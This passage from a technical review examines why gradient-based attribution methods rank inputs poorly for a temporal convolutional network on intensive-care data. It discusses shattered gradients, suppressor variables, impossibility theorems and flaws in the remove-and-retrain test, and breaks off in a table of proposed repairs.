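Nobody builds ordinary networks this way, and their gradient maps often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest the maps look sensible because a classifier's outputs also act as a rough model of what each class's inputs look like. If so, the gradient of an output points toward a more typical member of the class, and doesn't necessarily show what the network used to tell the classes apart.

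To test this, they trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained some networks with an extra term called score matching, which improves the implicit model of the inputs, and others with its reverse, which makes that model worse. For comparison, they also trained networks with a simple penalty on large gradients. They then generated images from each network and checked how often an independent classifier recognized the intended class.

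| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

In a removal test that masked the lowest-ranked pixels first, gradients from the networks trained with score matching and with a gradient penalty worked best, and those from the network trained with reversed score matching worked worst. Surprisingly, Srinivas and Fleuret explained the ordinary network better with gradients from the two best networks than with its own gradients. This suggests that a good gradient map partly reflects what images in general look like.

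All four networks have the same architecture and differ in accuracy by less than 6 percentage points, yet the quality of their gradients varies widely. A poor result for one trained TCN may therefore be due as much to how it was trained as to the TCN architecture.

### Shattered gradients

A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space, and its gradient jumps at the borders between them. As networks get deeper, these regions become so numerous that the gradients at different inputs have little in common. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated how fast this happens in networks with random weights.

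The gradient is a sum over all open paths through the network, and with random weights different paths contribute independently. The correlation between the gradients at two inputs therefore depends on how many paths are open for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the units in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Only half of the units active for one input are then active for the other, so the correlation halves with every layer, reaching $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers.

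A skip connection adds a path that the gradient can always pass through. With suitably scaled weights, the skip and the layer each add 1 to the variance of the gradient, while the skip adds 1 to the covariance and the layer adds ½. The correlation is therefore multiplied by $1.5/2=\tfrac34$ at each layer.

| Layers | Without skip connections | With a skip connection around each layer |
|---|---|---|
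| 4 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 50 | Below 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000006 |

Batch normalization, which rescales the activations during training, slows the decay much further in residual networks. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 for 100 layers, or 0.7 if the network also scales each layer's output to a tenth before adding it to the skip connection. They found the same contrast in convolutional networks on photographs, where the gradients kept visible structure at 50 layers with skip connections but not without them.

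The TCN has both ReLUs and skip connections, and each skip runs around two convolutions. If a convolution is treated like an ordinary layer, each block multiplies the correlation by $(1+\tfrac14)/2=0.625$, which leaves 0.15 after four blocks. Without the skips it would be 0.004. This estimate ignores the ReLU at the end of the first block, which could lower the correlation to about 0.08. The gradients of a TCN this size should therefore be moderately shattered before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, so the trained network's gradients may be less shattered.

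Like ReLU switching in general, shattering could explain why gradients work better on the LSTM, but it is less helpful for the Transformer.

The intensive-care results allow a rough check of whether shattering explains the TCN's failure. Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad's averaging as a remedy for shattering, so SmoothGrad should improve on saliency most where gradients are most shattered. Compared with saliency, it lowered the AUPRC area (lower is better) by 0.006 on the TCN, 0.007 on the LSTM, 0.038 on the Transformer and 0.091 on the IMV-LSTM. On AUROC, it did slightly worse than saliency on the TCN. Shattering is probably not the TCN's main problem, unless the noise was the wrong size for this network.

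### Suppressor variables

Some variables help a model without being related to the outcome. In a simple example, the class is $s=+1$ or $s=-1$, and $n$ is noise with a standard deviation of 2. The model receives

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=\tfrac{1}{10}\,n$$

Suppose $x_1=s+10x_2$, where $s$ is the class signal and $x_2$ is noise unrelated to the class. The model $f=x_1-10x_2$ subtracts the noise from $x_1$ and recovers $s$ exactly. Its gradient is $(1,-10)$, so saliency ranks $x_2$ first, even though $x_2$ is pure noise. Variables like $x_2$ are called suppressors.

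This ranking would do poorly on a removal test with retraining. Saliency ranks $x_2$ first, but a model retrained without $x_2$ can still classify 69 percent of examples correctly from $x_1$, while one retrained without $x_1$ performs at chance. Removing one variable at random leaves an average accuracy of about 60 percent, so saliency does worse than random ranking, even though its scores are the model's exact weights.

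Putting both variables on the same scale solves the problem in this example but not in general. Suppose five variables each contain $s+n$ plus their own small error, and a sixth contains only $n$. The best linear model averages the five and subtracts the sixth, so each informative variable gets a weight of 0.2 and the suppressor gets −1.

Multiplying by the input doesn't reliably help either. In the two-variable example with $s=1$ and $n=-3$, integrated gradients with a reference input of zero gives $x_1$ a score of −2 and $x_2$ a score of 3. Ablation gives the same scores because the model is linear. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives scores for many methods on a similar two-variable problem. Many of the methods give the suppressor a nonzero score, while some that account for the correlation between the variables give it zero.

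Whether a nonzero score for a suppressor is a mistake depends on what the score is for. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) counts a feature as important only if it has a statistical link to the outcome, or if the designers of the data put one there. A doctor looking for signs of illness would probably agree. But the model does use the suppressor, so a score that reflects this is faithful to the model.

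Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on 64-by-64-pixel images containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks. In some datasets the background was independent noise. In others they smoothed the noise, so background pixels carried information about the noise overlying the shape and could act as suppressors. The networks were a linear classifier, a four-layer fully connected network, and a CNN. The controls included random maps and edge filters, which ignore the network.

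In most cases the methods put more of their scores on the wrong pixels when the background was smooth. On two of the four tasks, one with moving shapes and one in which the class depended on a combination of both shapes, a simple edge filter beat nearly all methods on smooth backgrounds. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes separately for each background, and on three of the four tasks the shapes were fainter on the smooth one, which may explain some of the methods' worse performance there.

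The architecture made a difference too. The methods did best on the CNN when the shapes moved, but they did better on the fully connected network for two of the tasks with fixed shapes. No network was the hardest to explain on every task.

Hospital records may well contain suppressors. Men tend to have higher creatinine than women with equally healthy kidneys, so a network could use sex to correct the creatinine value even if both sexes died equally often. But all four intensive-care networks had the same variables, and there is no obvious reason why the TCN should rely on suppressors more than the others do.

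### Features that matter in other examples

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found image classifiers whose saliency rankings were worse than random. They trained some new networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and others on images that kept only the lowest-ranked pixels, then subtracted the second group's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking has an expected difference of zero, so a negative difference means the ranking did worse than random.

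| Network | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | House numbers (SVHN) | Positive |
| Fully connected | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | No better than random for most shares of pixels kept |
| ResNet50 | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Negative when fewer than 40% of pixels remained |
| ResNet18 | Photographs (ImageNet-10) | Negative when fewer than 40% of pixels remained |

The residual networks look worse than the fully connected ones, but they classified different images, which could explain the difference. When Shah and colleagues trained networks of the same designs to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to the input, the ranking became better than random on all four datasets, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the result.

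To find a cause, researchers built images from two blocks. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a fixed pattern of lines that carried no information. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. A fully connected network and a ResNet each classified 99.99 percent of the images correctly. Blanking the pattern changed almost no predictions, but the gradients highlighted both the pattern and the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

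Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for when the gradient also highlights places where other examples have their informative features. They proved that it can occur in a simplified setting where each example has $d$ blocks, with the signal in one of the first $d/2$ and only noise in the rest. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes whose gradient is equally large on all of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero on the others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this classifier, but in an experiment with ten inputs the trained network behaved as predicted.

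An exact gradient can rank features badly even when the model only adds up its inputs. If the signal is +1 or −1 in one of five places and the other four are zero, the sum always reveals the class. But the derivative of the sum is 1 for all five inputs, so saliency scores them equally. Integrated gradients with a reference input of zero identifies the one with the signal, because it multiplies the gradient by the input. Where uninformative entries have nonzero values, as in the pattern of lines, this multiplication may not remove the attribution that leaks onto them.

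A similar effect appears in the TCN that Ismail and colleagues tested on synthetic time series, where saliency, SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT-SHAP all had lower precision when the informative box moved. Hospital patients fall ill in different ways and at different hours, which should also encourage leakage. But leakage would affect any network that has learned to detect a signal in many places, not only the TCN.

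### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can be no better than random guessing. The result resembles the TCN finding but concerns a different task.

A user wants to know how a model responds when feature $j$ changes slightly from its current value $x_j$. There are two candidate answers, for instance that the output rises or that it falls, and the user has to choose between them from the attribution scores alone. The theorem has three conditions:

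- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the reference inputs. It is also linear: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- Some of the reference inputs lie outside the small range around $x_j$ that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way inside this range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

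Integrated gradients and SHAP meet the first condition. Bilodeau and colleagues define integrated gradients in a way that allows many reference inputs, so their definition also covers the exact version of GradientSHAP. Saliency and SmoothGrad are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Let $h$ be the user's rule, which turns the scores into a probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 0. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly choosing answer 0 over all models for which it is true, and sensitivity is the same for answer 1. The theorem states that

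$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Random guessing here means that a user ignores the scores and chooses answer 1 with probability $\tau$. The user then has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$, which add up to 1.

The proof constructs two models with opposite behaviour and the same score. With a single feature at $x=3$ and a reference input of 0, consider

$$f_0(x)=\begin{cases}-x/2 & x<2\\ x-3 & x\ge2\end{cases}\qquad f_1(x)=\begin{cases}x/2 & x<2\\ 3-x & x\ge2\end{cases}$$

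Near 3, $f_0$ rises and $f_1$ falls. Both are zero at 0 and at 3, so by completeness both get a score of 0, and any rule based on the score must treat them alike. If the rule chooses "falls" with probability $r$, it is right about $f_1$ with probability $r$ and about $f_0$ with probability $1-r$, so its sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1. With several features, the proof can add such functions together without changing their scores, because the attribution method is linear.

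The plain gradient is +1 for $f_0$ and −1 for $f_1$, so it gives the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the range around $x_j$ is small enough.

The theorem can't explain why gradients ranked the TCN's inputs so badly. It concerns the worst case over all possible models, while the removal test measures an average over patients for one trained network. Its conditions don't distinguish a TCN from an LSTM or a Transformer, yet integrated gradients beat the random ranking on those two. The gaps on the TCN were also small for saliency and SmoothGrad, which the theorem doesn't cover.

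Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, to see whether the problem occurs outside the worst case. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. Both tasks concern small changes around the current input, which favours local methods over integrated gradients.

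They recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. Ablation is a crude version of this that changes the feature only once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem relies on highly nonlinear models, for which failure is unsurprising, and that it suggests no solution. The first objection seems overstated, since the two functions above have one bend each. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

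Other results show that some reasonable requirements for attribution contradict each other. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the model's output, is impossible without a reference input. If a model always outputs 5, no feature matters and every score should be zero, but completeness would require the scores to add up to 5.

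*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (all features ordered, with no ties). Suppose two variables are identical, and of two equally accurate models, one uses only the first variable and the other uses only the second. A faithful ranking has to change between the models, so a stable ranking has to be wrong about one model or leave the variables tied. If an hourly record repeats a patient's age 24 times, a network can use any of the copies, so two equally accurate TCNs could have different correct rankings.

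## Whether the removal test can make a good ranking look random

The explanations so far assume that gradients ranked the TCN's entries badly in the intensive-care experiment and that ROAR measured this correctly. But gradient-based methods have also scored no better than random under ROAR on image classifiers, which have no time axis, and critics have attributed part of that result to ROAR itself.

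### ROAR on image classifiers

Hooker and colleagues applied the test to ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on photographs from ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Three of their rankings each used a single attribution map per image, computed with the plain signed gradient, integrated gradients, or guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients at every ReLU. Others combined the maps of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages these maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

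The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in percent after masking the top 90 percent of pixels. Lower values mean a better ranking.

| | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random ranking | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
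| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The three single-map methods did worse than both the random ranking and the edge filter, which does not use the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad on gradients did even worse on Birdsnap, leaving accuracy at 65.02 percent. Hooker and colleagues write that the single-map methods were worse than random at every share of pixels, but their full results contain small exceptions. For example, when guided backpropagation chose the first 10 percent of pixels on Birdsnap, accuracy fell to 58.47 percent, compared with 60.11 percent for random pixels.

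*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-10. When pixels were removed according to integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of DeepLIFT-SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70 percent of them were gone.

### Negative scores that give the class away

Signed scores can make a perfect ranking fail this test. Suppose a blood value is +1 in every patient who dies and −1 in every survivor, and the network predicts the risk of death from this value alone. With a reference input of zero, integrated gradients gives the blood value a positive score in the patients who die and a negative score in the survivors, and it gives every other entry a score of zero.

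Removing the highest scores first masks the blood value in the patients who die and leaves it in the survivors until the end. A retrained network receives 0 for one group and −1 for the other, so it still classifies everyone correctly. Ranking by magnitude instead removes the information immediately, because it masks the value in both groups.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this the sign issue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* and show it on handwritten digits. Part of a 7 looks like a 1, so those pixels count against the prediction "7" and get negative scores. The masking leaves these pixels in place, and the remaining "1" shape then indicates that the image was a 7.

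A pixel can even get a negative score when it raises the correct class's output. Suppose two classes have equal outputs, and a pixel raises the correct class's output by 0.5 and the other's by 1. After the softmax, the correct class's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.38, so an attribution computed from the probability is negative.

The results of Hooker and colleagues strongly hint at this problem. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and masks the rest. On Birdsnap, a network trained on the top 10 percent of pixels according to integrated gradients reached 62.64 percent accuracy, compared with 60.30 percent for the bottom 10 percent and only about 38 percent for a random 10 percent. Both ends of the ranking were far more informative than random pixels, as expected if the bottom end held large negative scores.

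When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which is equivalent to ranking by magnitude, the single-map methods became slightly better than random. The signs can therefore explain why these methods did worse than random, but not why they did only slightly better once the signs were removed.

Meng and colleagues ranked entries by absolute score from the start, so the sign issue is unlikely to have caused their TCN result. That result is fairly compared with the squared scores on ResNet-50. By that standard, a narrow gap over random is not unusual, and the larger gaps on the LSTM, the Transformer and the IMV-LSTM are better than expected.

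### Gradient-based methods under the corrected tests

Cai and colleagues propose ranking by magnitude or retraining on only the top-ranked pixels as remedies. To save time, they also tested versions that retrain only the network's last layer. This keeps the test closer to the network being explained, because the earlier layers don't change.

They compared the tests on three small image datasets, each with its own convolutional network, and repeated every retraining five times. The table gives accuracy (%) with 90% of the pixels masked. Higher is better in the "keep" columns, and lower is better in the others.

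| | Remove highest scores: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Keep highest scores: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Remove largest magnitudes, last layer only: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 32.9 | 19.1 | 15.3 |
| Gradient | 88.9 | 74.1 | 62.2 | 94.4 | 72.6 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 20.0 | 13.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 97.3 | 83.5 | 62.7 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 14.5 |
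| Integrated gradients | 97.0 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 99.0 | 83.9 | 72.0 | 11.4 | 19.7 | 13.2 |

Under the original test, no method beats random on any dataset. When the networks keep the highest-scoring features instead, integrated gradients clearly beats random on all three datasets, though SmoothGrad does about as well on CIFAR-10, and the plain gradient is no better than random on STL-10. When features are removed by the magnitude of their scores, the methods beat random on MNIST and, by a small margin, on STL-10. On CIFAR-10, all three methods remain slightly worse than random even with this correction for sign.

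Cai and colleagues then tested two pretrained ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the Swin Transformer, again retraining only the last layer. The next table shows accuracy with 40 percent of the pixels masked.

| | ResNet-50: keep highest scores | ResNet-50: remove largest magnitudes | Swin: keep highest scores | Swin: remove largest magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
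| Gradient | 36.4 | 32.7 | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Gradient times input | 46.2 | 29.2 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.9 | 25.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| GradientSHAP (expected gradients) | 51.1 | 25.2 | 67.8 | 50.4 |
| Integrated gradients with noise | 57.6 | 22.3 | 69.3 | 38.5 |

On both networks, SmoothGrad is among the best methods for removing pixels and the worst for keeping them, probably because a gradient's sign alone is a poor guide to whether a pixel supports the class. A positive derivative means that a brighter pixel would help the class, but the pixel may be dark. Keeping the pixels with the highest signed gradients therefore discards many of the important ones. A test that depends on signs suits methods whose signs show support for the class, such as integrated gradients.

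Integrated gradients did well on ResNet-50 but stayed close to random on the Swin Transformer, so a method can fail on one architecture even after the correction. Cai and colleagues suggest that the line from the reference input to the actual input may run mostly through a region where the output is saturated, or that effects along the line may cancel. For $f=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$ with reference input $(0,0)$, for example, the gradient is zero everywhere on the line, although changing either input alone would change the output.

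Adding noise to the points on the line restored good results on the Swin Transformer. Noise helped much less on the intensive-care TCN, where SmoothGrad's gap in AUPRC was only 0.024. Cancellation along a straight line can't explain the weak result for saliency, because saliency uses no such line. The two failures therefore probably have different causes.

The argument for the new tests is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expect integrated gradients to win on theoretical grounds, then treat its win as evidence that keeping pixels is the better test. Keeping pixels also leaves another distortion in place, which raises accuracy and makes the methods look better than they are.

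### Masks that reveal the class

A retrained network can learn from the positions of the masked pixels as well as from the pixels that remain. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentioned these extra cues, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured how much they matter.

Their example is a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, and the test masks it. The mask is on the same side as the object was, so a retrained network can use the mask's position to answer correctly. Accuracy therefore does not fall, which makes the good method look useless.

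With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the masked input, and with $I$ for the information that one quantity carries about another, they write

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The last term can offset the second, but it is zero if the network can tell exactly which pixels the test masked, as it nearly always can when all masked pixels have the same value.

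To see how much the mask reveals, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. The network reached almost 80 percent accuracy on masks from integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of each image, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

One remedy is to fill each masked pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to recognize. This changed the ranking of four related methods. With a fixed replacement value, the noise-averaged version of integrated gradients was the worst of the four when the most important pixels were removed first, and the best when the least important pixels were removed first. With the new replacement, it was the best in both tests.

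Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. The correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining, which cut the computing time for one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. These correlations compare the methods with each other, so they don't show how many beat chance.

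Mask leakage could also have affected the intensive-care study. Each patient's scores were computed with the original network on the complete record. If the highest-scoring entries differ between high-risk and low-risk patients, the mask reveals part of that network's prediction. A masked illness flag is easy to spot because it holds the training-set mean, such as 0.013 for an illness that affects 1.3 percent of patients, instead of the usual 0 or 1. Other masked entries are harder to spot because Meng and colleagues also used the mean for variables that were never measured in a patient.

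A mask contains no information about the patient if it is random or the same for everyone. Leakage therefore worsens the test results only of methods that tailor their scores to the patient. ArchDetect may rank entries in much the same order for everyone, in which case leakage would have little effect on its results.

### Copies that survive the masking

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundancy is a problem, because accuracy may not fall until the last copy of a piece of information is removed. They hoped to detect this by testing the removal of different shares of the pixels. In an hourly patient record, however, there can be enough copies to hide even a perfect ranking's advantage over a random one.

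A patient's age fills 24 entries. Suppose a network reads the age only from the last hour. A faithful ranking puts that entry first and mixes the other 23 copies with the useless entries in arbitrary order. On average, the last copy then disappears when the test has masked about 95.8 percent of the record, compared with 96.0 percent under a completely random ranking, so the test can hardly distinguish the faithful ranking from a random one.

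If the network instead relies equally on all 24 copies, a faithful ranking places them next to each other and the test removes them together. ROAR therefore gives better results for networks that use many copies of the same value, whether or not their attributions are more faithful.

A ranking can also know the right variable and still fail because it is uneven over time. Suppose the test has masked half of all entries, including each copy of an important variable with a probability of 90 percent. If the copies are independent, at least one survives in

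$$1-0.9^{24}=92\%$$

of patients. The retrained network can find it, because the masked copies all hold the mean. With random masking, a copy survives in practically every patient. A strong preference for the right variable thus gains little until it covers nearly every hour.

Laboratory values have the same problem as age and the other constant variables, but to a lesser degree. Doctors may order a test only once or twice a day, and the forward and backward filling spreads each result over many hours.

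Redundancy also favours smooth attribution maps, since neighbouring pixels or hours often contain similar information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in ROAR and the test by Rong and colleagues, and lists the intensive-care study as one that used ROAR. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, smoothing alone made one method's detailed map perform as well as those of methods that produce smooth maps. This bias may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad succeeded, as they tended to remove whole objects where the other methods removed scattered pixels.

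### The replacement value

The value that replaces a masked feature can change which attribution method ranks first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 by how fast the model's output fell as they masked the top-ranked pixels, without retraining. The order of the methods changed greatly depending on whether the replacement was a constant, noise or a blurred version of the surroundings.

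They prove that this happens even for a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by $w_ix_i$, so integrated gradients and ablation give the best ranking when their reference input is zero. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, so the best ranking depends only on the gradient, as it does in saliency and SmoothGrad.

More generally, replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output of a linear model by $w_i(x_i-r_i)$. This is also the integrated-gradients score if the reference input equals the replacement. The reference and replacement values differed in the intensive-care study, where Meng and colleagues drew reference values at random between 0 and 1 but replaced masked entries with their training-set means.

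Suppose two entries each have a weight of 1 and a reference value of 0.5. The first has a value of 3 and a mean of 3, and the second has a value of 1 and a mean of 0. Integrated gradients scores them 2.5 and 0.5, but masking the first changes nothing, while masking the second changes the output by 1. Masking never has an effect when a patient had no readings of a variable, because those entries already hold the mean. If a method ranks these entries highly, they count toward its share of masked entries even though masking them removes nothing.

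Retraining makes the replacement value matter less, since the new network learns to treat it as uninformative, but it can't help with entries that masking leaves unchanged. This mismatch affects all four sequence networks, however, and should also have hurt ablation if ablation used the random reference values. Ablation did well on every network, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the main problem on the TCN.

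### Tests that favour one class

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found that masking can affect one class more than another. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four single-variable datasets. They suspect that a network can associate a replacement value, such as zero, with one class, so masking the important entries of an example from that class may strengthen the prediction. Their score is the difference in effect between removing the least relevant points first and removing the most relevant points first, so a random ranking has an expected score of zero. Plain gradients often scored near or below zero, while integrated gradients generally did better.

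A follow-up paper, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), used eight synthetic datasets with known signal locations. The classes differed only in the signal's strength or length. On seven of the eight datasets, attributions located the signal better in the class with the stronger or longer signal. On six of the eight, they scored better on the removal test in the opposite class.

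In one case, ResNet classified sine waves as weak or strong. Occlusion's score for locating the signal rose from 0.308 on the weak waves to 0.681 on the strong ones, but its removal score with zeros fell from 0.561 to 0.231. Over all datasets and classes, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. These results show that a poor removal score is weak evidence that a method missed the signal. They don't prove the removal test wrong, because a network may need only part of the signal.

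These experiments did not retrain the networks, which should weaken any link between a replacement value and a class. However, the classes in the intensive-care data are very unequal in size, and the study's measures weight them differently. AUPRC depends heavily on the 7.4 percent of patients who died, while the trustworthiness measure averages over all patients and so mostly reflects survivors. Meng and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the best gradient-based method for the TCN on AUPRC and the worst on trustworthiness. This could happen if SmoothGrad's masks damaged predictions mainly for the patients who died.

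### Effects that cancel

Removing several entries together can hide their effects even if the network isn't retrained. Suppose one entry raises the output by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. If a method correctly ranks these two first, removing both leaves the output unchanged. If another method picks two weaker entries that each raise the output by 0.2, removing them lowers the output by 0.4, so that method looks better.

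TIMING, a variant of integrated gradients for time series, came with two measures that avoid this. Cumulative prediction difference (CPD) removes the top-ranked entries one after another and adds up the absolute changes:

$$\text{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left|f\big(x^{(k)}\big)-f\big(x^{(k+1)}\big)\right|$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-ranked entries. If the effects are additive, the first method in the example gets 0.6 and the second 0.4. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum with the lowest-ranked entries removed first, so a good ranking has a high CPD and a low CPP. Both measures run the original network on masked inputs, so they have the problem that ROAR was meant to solve. A ranking can also get a high CPD by making the output jump back and forth on unnatural inputs.

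Cancellation probably did not cause the TCN result. Meng and colleagues retrained the network and measured how well it separated patients who died from survivors. An entry that lowers the risk is as useful for separating them as one that raises it, so the effects of losing both do not cancel out. But cancellation can distort the attribution scores if a method masks entries in blocks, as occlusion does.

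### Why ablation and occlusion differ so much

On the TCN, ablation has an area of 0.479 and occlusion has an area of 0.609. The two methods would do the same calculation if each of occlusion's blocks held a single entry and both methods used the same reference input, so the difference must come from these settings. Meng and colleagues don't state the size of occlusion's blocks.

On AutoInt, the network that received summary values instead of an hourly table, occlusion, permutation and Shapley sampling all have an AUROC area of 0.866, and their AUPRC areas are 0.456, 0.454 and 0.456. Three different calculations would be unlikely to agree this closely unless they produced nearly the same ranking.

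This may have happened because all three methods were set to give each hour a single score, shared by its 164 variables. AutoInt's input has no hours, so all its features would get the same score and be ranked in the order the computer stored them. On the other networks, the test would mask complete hours. Copies of the constant variables and of many filled-in values would then remain unmasked until almost the end, which fits areas close to random.

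This is an inference from the numbers, and the study does not report it. If it is right, the three methods' poor results do not show whether perturbation can rank single entries. The differences between their areas and the random ranking's area would also be a poor measure of noise, because masking whole hours differs systematically from masking scattered entries.

The methods may also have differed in their reference input. Meng and colleagues write that methods requiring one received random values unless otherwise specified. Common software fills in zeros for ablation if the user provides none. If that happened here, the two most successful methods, ablation and ArchDetect, would both have used zeros, and part of their lead over integrated gradients could come from the reference input.

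### Distortions that could single out the TCN

All four sequence networks received the same records, with the same copies, replacement values and class imbalance. A distortion can therefore affect the TCN differently from the other networks only through how the TCN handles masked data after retraining or through the masks its gradients produce.

The retrained TCN is not especially robust to random masking, which would hardly hurt a model that was unusually good at reconstructing masked values. The area under its random curve is 0.061 below its unmasked AUPRC, compared with 0.045 for the LSTM, 0.024 for the Transformer and 0.100 for the IMV-LSTM.

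The placement of the masks is a more plausible cause. Uneven path counts and ReLU switching may scatter the TCN's highest scores across the hours, so masking those entries leaves copies of their values in neighboring hours. An LSTM's gradient fades over earlier hours, so its highest scores would fall in the most recent hours, and the test would mask those hours as a block. This advantage for the LSTM is limited because the early hours still contain every constant variable.

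ReLU switching could also increase mask leakage. If different ReLUs are active for high-risk and low-risk patients, the TCN's highest scores may fall on different entries in the two groups, and a retrained network could learn to predict risk from which entries were removed. Transformers usually contain similar switches, so leakage alone would not easily explain why the Transformer did better.

Either distortion is still possible even though ablation and ArchDetect succeeded on the TCN. ArchDetect's masks probably differ little between patients, and both methods may score the copies of a variable more evenly across hours than gradients do. A distortion is also consistent with results that involve no masking. On the synthetic data of Ismail and colleagues, all six gradient-based methods had better precision than a random ranking on the TCN.

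Both explanations would be fairly easy to test on the hospital data. Training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show whether the TCN's masks predict death better than the LSTM's. Averaging each variable's scores over the 24 hours and then masking all its copies together would show whether the TCN's gradients scored the right variables highly.

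## Changing the method or the training to get better rankings

Several groups have tried to improve gradient-based feature rankings for time series without establishing why they fail. Some change the attribution method and leave the network as it is. Others train a different network whose gradients are easier to use, so the explanation no longer describes the original model. A hospital that wants to explain risks its TCN has already reported can only change the attribution method.

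Ismail's group proposed a change to the attribution method, temporal saliency rescaling, in 2020 and a change to the training, saliency guided training, in 2021. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) modifies integrated gradients. Nobody has tested any of the three on Meng and colleagues' intensive-care TCN.

| Repair | What it changes | Tested on a TCN? | Compared with a random ranking on a TCN? |
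|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal saliency rescaling | The explanation | Yes, on synthetic data | Not in the main results |
| Saliency guided training | The model | Yes, on synthetic data | Yes |
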